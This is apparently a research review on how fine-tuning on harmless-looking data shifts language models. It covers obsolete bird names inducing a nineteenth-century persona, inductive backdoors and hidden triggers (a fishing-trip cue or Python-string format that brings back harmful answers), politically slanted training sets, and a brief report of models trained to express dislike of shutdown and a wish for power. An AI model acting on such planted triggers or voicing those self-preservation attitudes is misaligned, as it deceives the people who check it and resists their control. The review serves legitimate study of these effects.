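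Training on seemingly harmless preferences can affect Qwen too. *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, from the same fellowship as the Trump-style experiment, reports that training on unpopular tastes in music, architecture and other areas made both GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct broadly misaligned. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) also found political shifts after training on innocuous-seeming text about restricted topics. Terry's result is therefore weak evidence that training on preferences can't shift a model's politics. It's better evidence that a model may not learn from an association that seems obvious to a person, such as the one between Southern teams and conservative views.

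## Outdated bird names: a word list that brings back the nineteenth century

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer the request "Name a bird species" with outdated names. The model then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century, even on subjects unrelated to birds. When asked how many states there are in the US, for example, it answered 38. The result was much clearer than in Terry's very similar experiment, where a model learned to answer one question with the names of sports teams and its politics didn't shift as predicted.

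### The names and the controls

The names come from *Birds of America*, which the naturalist and painter John James Audubon finished in 1838, and many of them are now obsolete. Audubon's Swallow-tailed Hawk is now the Swallow-tailed Kite, and his Black-capped Titmouse is the Black-capped Chickadee. The training set has 208 of these obsolete names, each given as the whole answer to a request to name a bird.

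Training made three passes over the examples and used LoRA, which changes only a small set of added weights. Each name is two or three words long, so all the answers together come to about 500 words. The bird set is instruction data rather than running text, because each name answers a request. But the answers are only names from a book, and nobody wrote them to teach the model a manner or an opinion.

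*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reuses the data and describes two lists of modern names that served as comparisons in the original experiment. One has 171 names from Audubon's book that are still current, such as Sharp-shinned Hawk and Prothonotary Warbler. The other has names that a language model produced.

The list from Audubon's book is the more useful control. It has the same source, country, subject and format as the obsolete names, so it should have the same effect if the model is only reacting to Audubon, to birds or to training on one-line answers. The model probably gives both sets of names similarly low probabilities, since an assistant asked to name one bird will usually pick something like a robin. Training on "Prothonotary Warbler" therefore changes the weights a lot, just as training on an obsolete name does. The main difference is whether a modern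 person would use the name.

Clarke and colleagues also made a list that gives the modern name of each of Audubon's birds, such as Black-legged Kittiwake for his Kittiwake Gull. A model trained on that list alone would be an even closer control, since the two sets would contain the same birds. But four of the obsolete names have no modern equivalent, and the researchers' default list gives the wrong species for five others.

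### A page of text with no opinions in it

Unlike the angry reply about boiling water in Denver, the bird list has no sarcasm, insults, political slant or stance on any issue. Even the Trump-style rewrites of Wallace had whole sentences in a recognisable style, and their subject, evolution, left room for an authoritarian message. It's hard to see how "Arctic Yager" could express a view on anything, and a reader could learn only that the writer uses old names.

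The answer of 38 states must therefore come from what GPT-4.1 already associated with such names. They presumably appeared in its training data mostly in old books and in modern writing about those books, alongside much other material from the period.

Every training request was about birds, so the model could have learned only to use old names for birds. No example trained it to give the wrong number of states. Betley and colleagues tentatively suggest that a persona limited to birds is more complex than a general one, and that fine-tuning penalises the extra complexity.

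General damage from fine-tuning seems to have confused Terry's models, but it doesn't explain this result well. A confused model could give any wrong number of states, whereas this one answered 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889.

The answers don't all fit the same year, though. GPT-4.1 also cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention, which would suit the 1840s, when the US had at most 30 states. The country had 26 in 1838, when Audubon finished his book. Betley and colleagues allow for this inconsistency. They say the nineteenth-century persona could be a set of behaviours and characters that have only the century in common, and they don't mean one coherent character by it.

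The bird list is a strict test of what a model can infer, but it isn't very realistic. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) search for such datasets automatically, and in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* they give a list of bird names as an example of data that looks obviously engineered and is unlikely to appear in a real training mix. The nearest real case might be a natural history museum that fine-tunes a model on its old specimen labels. Those would also be names without opinions, but many of them would probably still be current.

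### Dated facts and dated opinions

The answers about the number of states and the age of the telegraph are weak evidence of a change in attitude, because a model can be wrong about the date without having old-fashioned opinions.

Clarke and colleagues asked their models ten questions, twenty times each. Roughly half the questions are about facts and half about opinions, though some could count as either. They took seven word for word from the original experiment and adapted the other three from its questions on gender roles, military technology and territorial expansion.

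| Mostly about facts | Mostly about opinions |
|---|---|
| How many states the US has | How men and women should divide labour |
| Recent advances in military technology | How nations should manage immigration |
| Which diseases to worry about | The best standard for stable money and banking |
| Which inventions will change everyday life | How to manage forests, wildlife and waterways |
| A story about the century's most important political figure | Which sources of energy to prioritise |

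The overall score combines the two columns. An LLM judge labelled each answer either ordinary or nineteenth-century, and the score is the share of nineteenth-century labels. A model that answered the five factual questions as if the year were 1880 and the other five like a modern assistant would score 50% without expressing any dated opinions.

Scores for each question, especially those on women's work and immigration, would be more informative about attitudes than the total is. It would also be useful to state today's date in the prompt, which should correct the answer about the number of states. If the model still answered that women belong at home, a mistake about the year would be a less plausible explanation.

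The judge was also lenient. Clarke and colleagues hand-checked 220 of the answers it had labelled nineteenth-century, and the main rater found a coherent persona in 55.5% of them. Much of the rest contained archaic or historical fragments without a consistent character. Two people rated a sample of 40. The main rater found a coherent persona in 47.5% of these, and a stricter second rater found one in 27.5%. If those shares held generally, a reported score of 50% would mean that between 14% and 28% of all answers had a coherent persona.

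The hand-checked answers came from Gemma 3 4B, a small model, and GPT-4.1 may well produce fewer stray fragments. But the judge's instructions closely followed those from the original experiment, so the original scores may also be somewhat too high.

### German city names and Israeli dishes

Betley and colleagues tried the same idea with places. They trained a model to use the German names of cities that used to be in Germany and are now in Poland or Czechia, such as Breslau for Wrocław. The model then behaved as if it were in Germany sometime between the 1920s and the 1940s.

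The names don't clearly point to the interwar and Nazi years. Breslau was a German city long before 1920, and many Germans still use the name. The model seems to have defaulted to that period, perhaps because so much writing about Germany's lost cities concerns it. The natural control is a list of cities that are still German, such as Hamburg and Munich. It keeps the country and the language the same, so any difference between models trained on the two lists would come from the old borders.

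A shift to 1930s Germany is more worrying than a shift to Audubon's America because the model could adopt the politics of the time. But it could also place itself in Berlin in 1935 and speak as an opponent of the regime, so a test of this set also has to score the era and the attitudes separately.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to name only Israeli foods when asked for a dish, and its answers to political questions became partisan in favour of Israel. Of the paper's harmless-looking lists, this one gives the most direct evidence that training on a non-political subject can change a model's politics, because a list of dishes, like a list of birds, contains no political argument.

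The researchers also examined the effect of this training with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into a large number of features, many of which correspond to recognisable subjects. After training on the dishes, features related to Israel in general became more active, but features related to Israeli food did not. This suggests that the model had learned to favour a country as a subject rather than just a menu. (OpenAI doesn't give outsiders access to GPT-4.1's internal activity, so this evidence must come from an open model.)

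Dishes changed a model's politics in the expected direction, while sports teams didn't. Terry used a different model, which may be part of the reason. The dishes also required a shorter inference, because an Israeli dish and a pro-Israel answer are both directly connected to Israel. To become more conservative, the model in the sports experiment had to connect a list of teams to the American South, and then to what many Southern voters think about abortion or welfare.

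Dishes from a neighbouring country such as Lebanon would make a good control for the Israeli set, because the two cuisines share many dishes but have very different political associations. If a model trained on Lebanese dishes also became more pro-Israel, the cause would have to be something other than the country, such as training on food or on giving short, definite answers.

In the paper's most extreme case, training on 90 individually harmless facts that match Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, led a model to adopt a Hitler persona and become broadly misaligned.

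### Weaker effects in smaller models

Betley and colleagues ran all their experiments on GPT-4.1 and repeated some on several open models. They say this rules out the possibility that the results are a quirk of GPT-4.1. That conclusion looks too strong for the bird names. According to Clarke and colleagues, the original paper reports a much weaker effect for one open model and no significant effect for Qwen 3 8B.

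Clarke and colleagues got similar results in their own runs. They trained Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 4B on 600 examples with obsolete names, and even the lenient judge labelled no more than 10% of the answers nineteenth-century. The average was below 5% after training on 5,000 such examples, and also after training on 5,000 examples with Audubon's surviving names.

The later experiment differed from the original in that each training request began with a user's name. Two of the researchers, James Chua and Owain Evans, had worked on both papers, so the repeat wasn't independent. A weak effect from the obsolete names alone also fit the later paper's argument, which is about data that has little effect until it is combined with other data. But the original paper's result for Qwen also suggests that the effect is weak.

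The small models seem to associate the names with the nineteenth century. When their training data also included many modern names for contrast, the judge labelled more than 70% of their answers nineteenth-century under some conditions. After training on the obsolete names alone, Qwen and Gemma may have learned only to give an old name when asked for a bird, whereas GPT-4.1 generalized further.

Model size may explain the difference. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4.1, but the model is almost certainly much larger than those with 4 or 8 billion weights. The models also had different earlier training, so comparing several sizes from one family would give better evidence. For now, a developer can't assume that a list that is harmless in a small model will be harmless in a large one.

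Results also vary between training runs of the same model on the same kind of data. The persona spread more widely in four of the Qwen runs on mixtures of old and modern names than in the others. In those four, at least 10% of the answers to prompts without a user's name were labelled nineteenth-century, and Clarke and colleagues left those runs out of their averages.

In a related experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to act as a particular US president when a string of digits contained that president's number, then tested it on presidents left out of the training data. The results split more sharply here, with the model succeeding under some random seeds (the arbitrary numbers that control the chance elements of training) and failing under others. In the successful runs, accuracy on the missing presidents jumped from chance to perfect during the second pass through the data.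 The training loss showed no matching jump, so the loss alone would not have revealed the change.

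## Economics, music and workplace advice: measured answers that shift a model's politics

Unlike the bird names and the dishes, most professional writing expresses some opinions, though politely and only on its own subject. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (July 2026), Robert Graham, Edward Stevinson and Yariv Barsheshat trained GPT-4.1 on 200 slanted but sober answers about economics, and the model's answers on criminal justice, medicine and education shifted in the same political direction. They trained on question-answer pairs rather than raw text, so this is an experiment in instruction tuning.

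Raw text may well spread opinions less widely than question-answer pairs do. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on liberal and conservative conversations and, separately, on invented documents about subjects such as factory farming and the gig economy. The conversations also changed how the models behaved in a test of gender bias. The documents changed the models' sentiment on directly related questions but not on loosely related ones. The conversations and documents covered different subjects, so format may not be the whole reason for the difference.

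### Fifty to two hundred polite answers

Graham and colleagues built several small datasets, most of them in matching versions that answer the same questions differently.

| Subject | Versions | Examples in each |
|---|---|---|
| Economics, in academic prose | right, left, balanced | 200 |
| Economics, in an assistant's tone | right, left, balanced | 200 |
| Business and finance advice | right, left, balanced | 62 |
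| Personal taste in music | right, left | 100 |
| What makes music good | classical snob, fan of everything | 150 |
| Food safety | scientific, accurate with a wellness tone, pseudoscientific | 100 |
| Workplace advice | focused on diversity and inclusion | 50 |
| Supplement marketing | promotional | 50 |

One economics question is about the best tax base. The right-leaning answer says that taxes on capital and profits are very inefficient and that taxing consumption is better. The left-leaning answer recommends progressive taxes that cover capital and wealth, and the balanced answer weighs efficiency against fairness. All three could come from a textbook. The researchers describe their data as factually defensible, except for the pseudoscientific food answers, which are deliberately false.

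The music answers are chattier and make the speaker easy to picture. The right-leaning speaker prefers country to hip-hop because country feels more real, and suggests Johnny Cash for the children because the lyrics are clean.

A stronger model wrote the training answers. For the right-leaning economics set, it was told to answer as an economist who emphasises market efficiency, so the answers come from a character with a political outlook even though they discuss only economics. GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on each set for four epochs.

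### Breadth and amplification

The researchers then asked each model about 500 questions on subjects ranging from the openly political, such as criminal justice, to the mundane, such as technology habits. GPT-4.1 also served as the judge, scoring each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For each question:

shift = mean score after training − mean score before training

A negative shift is a move to the right. The first of the researchers' two measures is breadth, the range of subjects outside the training data for which the average shift differs significantly from zero.

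The second measure, amplification, compares training with few-shot prompting, in which the original GPT-4.1 sees five of the training examples in its prompt:

amplification = shift after fine-tuning − shift after few-shot prompting

If the amplification is near zero, a few examples are enough to bring out the same associations, and training adds little.

### Shifts on subjects outside economics

The models trained on academic economics answers moved in the expected direction in all ten political and cultural categories.

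| Category | Right-leaning economics | Left-leaning economics | Balanced economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment and nature | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Non-Western politics | −0.23 | +0.20 | −0.04 |
| Education | −0.21 | +0.19 | −0.06 |
| History before 1900 | −0.20 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Personal relationships | −0.19 | +0.15 | −0.03 |
| Science and technology | −0.18 | +0.21 | −0.04 |
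| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Moral questions | −0.15 | +0.16 | −0.03 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
| Average | −0.20 | +0.19 | −0.05 |

The right-leaning model (Econ-Right) moved further on criminal justice than on economics questions held back from training, where it moved by −0.23. This is surprising, because *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that political shifts shrink as questions get further from the training topic. GPT-4.1 may have had more room to move right on crime. Before training, Gemma, the other model in the study, leaned further left on crime than on any other subject.

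Training on the balanced answers also moved GPT-4.1 to the right, by a small but statistically significant amount in every category. The researchers conclude that even balanced economics carries right-wing implications for this model. The shift could also have occurred because the model started slightly left of centre and learned to be neutral. On the held-back economics questions, it scored 0.54 before training and 0.50, the exact middle of the scale, afterwards. Kamal and colleagues also found that fine-tuning for ordinary tasks, such as classification and summarisation, shifted models' political scores.

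The balanced set is also a good control because it has the same questions, format and academic tone. Subtracting its average shift leaves −0.15 for the right-leaning answers and about +0.25 for the left-leaning ones, so by this measure the left-leaning data had the larger effect.

A second control is a set of 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. The economics models' scores barely moved on these, which the researchers take as evidence that the shift is ideological and not a general effect of fine-tuning. But an answer about jigsaws gives a judge little to score as left or right, so the score would probably stay near the middle however the model had changed. The food-safety models' answers to the same questions, scored from scientific to credulous, moved a lot, by −0.27 after training on the scientific set and +0.59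 after training on the pseudoscientific one.

Some of the shift looks like word association. In 160 choices between physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork or stir a pot, the models trained on right-leaning data picked right, clockwise and starboard about 54% of the time, up from 47% before that training. Those trained on left-leaning data picked them less often than before. Conservative people presumably don't prefer these directions. Choices between east and west, which have no such link to politics, stayed at 50%.

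### Business and workplace advice

The researchers deliberately slanted the economics answers, so they also made sets that a company might plausibly use. The 62 business questions cover topics such as pricing strategy, revenue forecasts and how to divide a portfolio. According to the researchers' figures, the right-leaning and left-leaning versions shifted GPT-4.1 about three-quarters as much as the academic sets did. The balanced version had almost no effect, averaging about −0.01.

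The business sets gave the cleanest result in the study because the control did not move, the two slanted versions moved in opposite directions, and the subject is less political than tax policy. Terry's lists of sports teams produced no such split.

Training on only 50 examples of workplace advice moved the model left by 0.15, about 90% as much as the left-leaning economics did. The researchers call the advice's slant incidental to the task, but it is obvious. When told that women leave a company at higher rates, the adviser calls this a systemic problem and recommends a pay audit. When asked about bringing everyone back to the office, it warns of the burden on carers and disabled staff. The researchers had no second set of workplace advice with a different slant, so part of the shift could come from training on human-resources advice of any kind.

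### Extreme answers

The researchers wrote 85 prompts to elicit hard-right views, such as race science, and another 85 to elicit hard-left ones, such as support for revolutionary violence. The judge scored how extreme each answer was, from 0 to 1. Many of these prompts are leading, so the researchers also picked out eight open questions of the form "What do you think about immigrants?" and asked each one 20 times.

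| Model | Hard-right prompts | Hard-left prompts | Extreme answers to open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 before training | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0% |
| Econ-Right | 0.28 | 0.31 | 28% |
| Econ-Balanced | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0% |
| Econ-Left | 0.17 | 0.37 | 1% |
| Music-Right | 0.65 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Music-Left | 0.28 | 0.40 | 6% |
| Workplace advice | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0% |
| Pseudoscientific food safety | 0.63 | 0.60 | 69% |

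Econ-Right's score rose by 0.19 on the hard-right prompts and by 0.20 on the hard-left ones. A model that had only moved right would not become more likely to defend communist violence, so part of the change is a general increase in extremity, or a tendency to argue for whatever position the prompt suggests. A political shift better explains the results for the music model trained on right-leaning answers, because its hard-right score rose about three times as much as its hard-left score.

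Econ-Balanced matched Econ-Right on the hard-right prompts, which suggests that fine-tuning on 200 academic paragraphs of any slant weakens GPT-4.1's resistance to leading questions. But the two models differed in a rerun with five answers to each prompt. With the results converted to the same scale, Econ-Right scored 0.40, Econ-Balanced 0.29 and the original model 0.14.

The open questions are better evidence, because they don't prompt an extreme answer and the balanced model never gave one. Econ-Right's rate of extreme answers was 70% on Jewish people and 45% on Black people, but zero on gay marriage and on women in leadership. In one answer, it attributed the remaining disparities between Black and white people mainly to differences in "acquired skills and preferences". With only eight questions, the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval is 7% to 48% around the 28%, and 23% to 80% around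 Music-Right's 51%.

The boundary between extreme and conservative is also debatable. The researchers reviewed every flagged answer and largely agreed with the judge. But one answer they list as extreme is that low-skilled immigration lowers native workers' wages and costs the state money for decades, which mainstream politicians often argue. Another is that ethnic groups differ in temperament for partly genetic reasons, which few people would call mainstream.

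### The same content in an assistant's tone

To test the effect of register, the researchers rephrased the academic economics answers in ordinary ChatGPT style without changing the questions, content or structure. The effect on Econ-Right depends heavily on how one measures it.

| Measure, for right-leaning economics | Academic tone | Assistant tone |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift, scored by the judge | −0.20 | −0.13 |
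| Extreme answers to open questions | 28% | 2% |
| Score on hard-left prompts | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Score on hard-right prompts | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Left-leaning picks in forced choices | 23% | 27% |

The assistant's tone cut the average shift by more than a third, but for the left-leaning answers it cut the shift only from +0.19 to +0.16. The effect also varied by subject. Econ-Right's shift shrank from −0.32 to −0.11 on criminal justice but hardly changed on the environment and education.

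Register made little difference in the forced choices, where the model picks one of two prepared answers and replies with a single letter. This suggests that the judge was partly reacting to tone, since a stern academic paragraph about prisons may seem more right-wing than a friendly one that recommends the same policy. But the fall in extreme answers from 28% to 2% is too large for tone alone to explain. An assistant's manner may make a model less likely to volunteer harsh views without much changing its preferences when it has to choose.

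Writing the training text in the assistant's tone isn't reliable protection, though. The classical-music model gave extreme answers to 7% of the open questions after training on professorial prose and to 12% after training on the assistant version. The model trained to enjoy all music shifted less on average when its training text used the assistant's tone, but its score on the hard-left prompts doubled from 0.18 to 0.36.

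One possible reason register matters is its effect on the training loss. GPT-4.1 already gives high probabilities to the words of a typical ChatGPT answer, so training on such an answer changes the weights less. In *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026), researchers rewrote training answers to resemble the model's own style, and the model started with a lower loss and forgot less of what it could already do. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that fitting a teacher's style can by itself make a model forget, even when every example is correct.

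Both of those papers concern forgetting, not politics, and Graham and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, the model should also have picked up less of the economic slant from the assistant version. The researchers could check that with the held-back economics questions, but they published scores on them only for the academic version. A fairer comparison would be to train on the assistant version for longer, until both models leaned equally far right on economics, and then ask them about prisons.

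### Five examples in a prompt

For the few-shot comparison, the researchers gave the original GPT-4.1 five training examples and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics. On economics, this moved the model nearly as far as fine-tuning did. Five right-leaning examples moved it by −0.22, compared with −0.23 for fine-tuning, and five left-leaning examples moved it by +0.22, compared with +0.26.

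Outside economics, the left-leaning examples moved the model by +0.15 on average, about three-quarters of the +0.21 that training produced in this comparison. The right-leaning examples moved it by only −0.01, while training moved it by −0.21. On criminal justice, the right-leaning examples moved it slightly left, by 0.07.

Graham and colleagues recommend few-shot prompting as a way to preview the effects of fine-tuning with little compute, because it indicates the direction of the shift. This works for Econ-Left. With Econ-Right, however, prompting produced almost no political change outside economics, while fine-tuning produced a large one. The preview also failed for the classical-music set, where the examples moved GPT-4.1 slightly left and training moved it slightly right.

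The amplification is also partly due to quantity, because the prompt contained five examples and the training set contained 200. Based on the published training totals, the 200 examples come to roughly 46,000 tokens, well within GPT-4.1's limit of about a million tokens per prompt. Putting all 200 in the prompt would separate the effect of changing the weights from the effect of seeing forty times as many examples.

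The researchers also tried the preview on an earlier experiment that had trained GPT-4.1 to claim to be conscious. They measured how often the models expressed twenty attitudes, such as a wish for memory or a dislike of being shut down. The average was 31.5% for the trained model and 27.4% for the model with ten examples in its prompt. The gap was much larger on some attitudes. For example, the prompted model expressed a wish for more power in 87% of its answers, compared with 51% for the trained one.

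### Mixing in generic data

Adding ordinary data is a common remedy for the side effects of narrow training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) suggested it in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, which showed that training on a narrow subject leaves strong traces of that subject in a model's internal activity. Graham and colleagues followed this suggestion by adding 200 generic answers about programming, productivity and household tasks to the 200 economics answers.

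The left-leaning model kept about half its shift, averaging +0.10, and still differed significantly from the original in all ten categories. The right-leaning model kept only about a tenth of its shift, averaging −0.02, and differed significantly in two. The researchers write in their abstract that the effect "survives mixing with generic data", which overstates the right-leaning result.

They suggest that GPT-4.1 leans left to begin with, so right-leaning training has to work against it and suffers more from dilution. Another possibility is that the generic data pushed both models left. The two shifts can be split into a part that depends on the slant and a part common to both models:

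slant effect = (left model's shift − right model's shift) / 2

common effect = (left model's shift + right model's shift) / 2

Without the generic data, the slant effect is about 0.20 and the common effect is about zero. With it, they are 0.06 and +0.04. On this reading, mixing removed about 70% of the slant's influence in both directions, and the asymmetry comes from a small leftward push on both models. Training GPT-4.1 on the 200 generic answers alone would show whether those answers push the model left.

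Mixing in harmless data may also hide a trait that is still in the weights. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no harmful answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. Similarly, GPT-4o answered ordinary questions well even when 90% of its training data was insecure code. After training on a mixture with just 20% insecure code, it gave harmful answers 22.3% of the time when it had to format them as a Python string.

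In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad security, legal and medical advice, and added generic data with good answers. The added data cut harmful answers to broad questions from more than a third to between 1.9% and 5.6%. Including one sentence about the user's situation in the relevant field brought the rate back up to 18.9% for security, 41.9% for law and 58.2% for medicine. They attribute this to a false correlation in the training data. The model sees the narrow subject only with bad answers and other subjects only with good ones, so it can learn to behave badly whenever the narrow subject comes up.

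Their remedy is to copy opening sentences from the bad-advice prompts and attach them to some of the generic requests, without changing the good answers. With the same amount of added data, the rates after a cue fell to 2.6%, 6.1% and 12.8%. Sentences from everyday chats, unrelated to the training subject, gave most of the benefit (6.0%, 15.3% and 22.3%). Repeating the generic examples without the extra sentences didn't help.

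These experiments concern harmful advice, not politics, but they suggest a gap in the economics result. The researchers tested the mixed models mostly on subjects far from economics. Econ-Right appeared to have lost almost all of its rightward lean on criminal justice, but it might still lean right if the user first mentioned a budget deficit. The remedy would need some adapting for this kind of data, because the published economics question has no opening sentence to copy.

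### Results without a judge, and a second model

GPT-4.1 was both the model under test and the judge, so the tests that need no judge are stronger evidence. In the 159 forced choices, Econ-Right picked the left-leaning option 23% of the time, Econ-Balanced 60% and Econ-Left 84%. These gaps appear on subjects such as health and relationships as well as politics.

The researchers also used OpinionsQA, a set of 1,506 Pew Research Center survey questions, to measure how closely each model's answers matched those of American Democrats and Republicans. The original GPT-4.1 was closer to Democrats by 0.047. This gap fell to 0.008 for Econ-Right and rose to 0.072 for Econ-Left.

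In the separate scores for each party, Econ-Right came closer to Republicans (from 0.662 to 0.703) without moving away from Democrats. Econ-Left moved away from Republicans without coming closer to Democrats, and Econ-Balanced came closer to both. So neither slanted dataset moved the model toward one party and away from the other, although the difference between the scores makes it look that way.

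The results were weaker in the replication on Gemma 3, Google's open 12-billion-parameter model. On the judge's scores, Econ-Right moved by −0.04 and Econ-Left by +0.09. But balanced economics moved Gemma by −0.06, further right than the right-leaning answers did, so these scores alone give no evidence that the right-leaning slant had any effect. The forced choices do give some evidence, since Gemma's share of left-leaning picks fell from 39% to 32% after the balanced set and to 21% after the right-leaning one.

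The left-leaning economics result is better supported, because that set moved Gemma left on both tests while the balanced set moved it right. The researchers report that both right-leaning music sets shifted Gemma to the right, but according to the judge's scores, the classical-music set moved it left by an amount indistinguishable from zero.

### Wellness talk and supplements

The food-safety sets repeat the experiment on a scale from scientific to credulous. One set keeps the scientific answers' accurate content but is written in the style of a glossy wellness magazine, with talk of wholesome food and unbroken cold chains. After training on it, GPT-4.1 moved towards the credulous end by 0.49 on health questions, 0.55 on architecture questions and only 0.21 on broader science questions.

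Some of that must be the judge reacting to the voice again, so the researchers also tested whether the models push back when users describe delusions or dangerous plans, such as skipping chemotherapy. On a scale where 1 is full pushback, the original model scored 0.74 and the wellness-voiced one 0.58. A user who blamed a new 5G tower for intrusive thoughts got sympathy instead of a correction. The deliberately false food set lowered the score to 0.10 and was the only set that did much harm to the model's arithmetic.

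Training on supplement marketing lowered the model's pushback to 0.59, although every claim in the marketing had some research behind it. The model also picked up the sales style. The training answers end by offering the customer a product, and when a user asked about landlords, the model argued against them and ended with "Want to join the housing reading group?"

Right-leaning business advice lowered the pushback score to 0.51, the lowest outside the false food set, so belief in pseudoscience can't be the only cause of lower pushback. Academic Econ-Right raised the score to 0.82. Business advice mostly helps a client carry out a plan, and a model trained on it may have learned to help with plans, good or bad. This is a guess, but it fits the result for balanced business advice, which also lowered the score, to 0.67.

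### One training run per dataset

The researchers presented the paper at the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop (2026), which welcomes work in progress but assigns at least three reviewers to each submission. The main weakness, which a longer paper could fix, is that the published GPT-4.1 results come from 22 models, only one for each training set. The confidence intervals account for the choice of questions and chance variation in the answers, but not for variation between training runs. In Betley and colleagues' president experiment, the random seed alone determined whether the model generalised. Here, several pairs of datasets produced opposite shifts, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, though it could easily explain a single surprising figure, such as the low pushback after business advice.

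The researchers also chose the test categories by hand, and they point out on their conference poster for *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* that they could detect only the shifts they had thought to look for. Their choice of categories could also make the change in the model look broader than it is. American opinions on prisons, the environment, education and morality tend to go together, so a model that has picked up one political identity will shift on all of them at once. Significant shifts in ten categories are therefore much weaker evidence than ten independent results would be.

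## Instruction data: more precise, with side effects of its own

The economics and music answers were paired with questions, a format that should give a developer closer control than raw text does. But some developers paste in existing text as the answers, and even carefully written answers can teach a model things nobody meant to teach.

### Uncivil posts as answers

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Noisy Data for Political Argument Generation and Post Guidance*, Churina and Jaidka (2024) trained a model to answer requests with real political posts, which were unedited, unlike the Denver reply. They wanted to know whether prompts could remove the hostility of such posts while keeping their relevance and tone.

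They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on CLAPTON, a collection of 25,527 labelled posts (16,845 from Twitter and 8,682 from Reddit). The labels mark whether a post gives reasons, whether it invites a reply, and whether it is uncivil (abusive, racist, threatening or exaggerating). Among posts that give reasons, 20.6% of those from Twitter and 14.8% of those from Reddit are uncivil.

For the tests, the researchers reduced each held-out post to its keywords, so that the model couldn't copy the original tone, and asked for a new post in the style of one of the sites. Some requests added an instruction to be respectful, avoid swear words and stay positive. They also tried GPT-3.5 Turbo without fine-tuning, giving it either no examples or a few in the prompt. Perspective API scored all the posts from 0 to 1.

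| Source of the posts | Respect | Compassion | Curiosity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit users | 0.582 | 0.606 | 0.698 | 0.180 |
| Model fine-tuned on Reddit | 0.520 | 0.530 | 0.760 | 0.210 |
| Model with a few Reddit examples | 0.557 | 0.468 | 0.939 | 0.064 |
| Twitter and Reddit users | 0.480 | 0.437 | 0.509 | 0.187 |
| Model fine-tuned on both | 0.440 | 0.430 | 0.614 | 0.176 |
| Model with a few examples from both | 0.538 | 0.429 | 0.929 | 0.073 |

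The fine-tuned models' posts were about as toxic as the human posts they were trained on. When the model was shown a few examples instead of being trained, its posts were more than 60% less toxic than the human ones. But these posts didn't sound much like social media. They scored far higher on curiosity than real users' posts, and the researchers describe the ones written under the politeness instruction as long, overly polite and robotic.

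Prompting removed only part of the hostility that came with fine-tuning. Churina and Jaidka report that prompting reduced personal attacks on authors and other commenters but had little wider effect. Most other kinds of toxicity increased in the fine-tuned models' posts. This is plausible, because a model can drop insults and swear words and still be hostile. One fine-tuned model accused other users of being paid Russian bots without swearing. GPT-3.5 Turbo, without fine-tuning, ended an otherwise polite invitation to discuss open government with the hashtag "#sheisacrook", which was probably among the keywords from the original post.

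Removing the uncivil posts before training might work better than an instruction afterwards. The researchers did make a cleaned set of 23,970 posts, but their results include no model fine-tuned on it. They conclude that cleaning has limited potential from the scores of prompted models, which is a different test. (Elsewhere they recommend fine-tuning on clean data.)

The cleaning also seems to have missed many uncivil posts. It removed 1,557 posts, but the paper's percentages imply about 2,600 uncivil posts among those that give reasons. The researchers acknowledge that inaccurate detection of hate speech made it hard to produce a clean set.

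Fine-tuning didn't make the posts much better as arguments either. The researchers counted moves such as agreeing, disagreeing and citing an outside source in a set of Twitter posts. The human posts had 52, the fine-tuned model's posts had 16, and the few-shot posts also had 16. Without examples or fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced none.

All of the requests were for political posts, so the experiment provides no evidence about leakage.

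### Teaching a political side on purpose

Other researchers have used instruction data to give a model a political stance deliberately. Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, began with posts from Truth Social, a platform with a mostly conservative audience, and from Democratic-leaning forums on Reddit. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, then prepared the data:

1. It discarded posts that were of low quality or didn't fit the intended ideology.
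2. It wrote a request that each remaining post could answer. This gave 9,000 right-leaning pairs and 11,000 left-leaning ones.
3. For a second kind of dataset, it wrote two new answers to each request, one that fits the ideology and one that opposes it. There were 2,800 right-leaning examples of this kind and 2,300 left-leaning ones.

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on these sets with LoRA, for which one graphics processor was enough. For the sets with two answers, they used direct preference optimisation, which trains on the contrast between a preferred answer and a rejected one:

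L = −log σ(β × [change in log p(preferred) − change in log p(rejected)])

Each change is relative to the model before training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β, which was 0.1 here, controls how strongly the loss responds to the difference. The loss falls whenever the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

The two answers should therefore differ only in their politics, but they don't always. In one example from the right-leaning set, the user asks how to ensure that sources on geopolitical history are credible. The preferred answer relies on conservative think tanks, Fox News and Breitbart, while the rejected answer recommends cross-checking several reputable outlets, academic journals and fact-checking sites. Training on this pair teaches the model which outlets a conservative might trust, but it also makes the model less likely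 to recommend cross-checking. The training would have been more precise if both answers had recommended cross-checking, but with different outlets.

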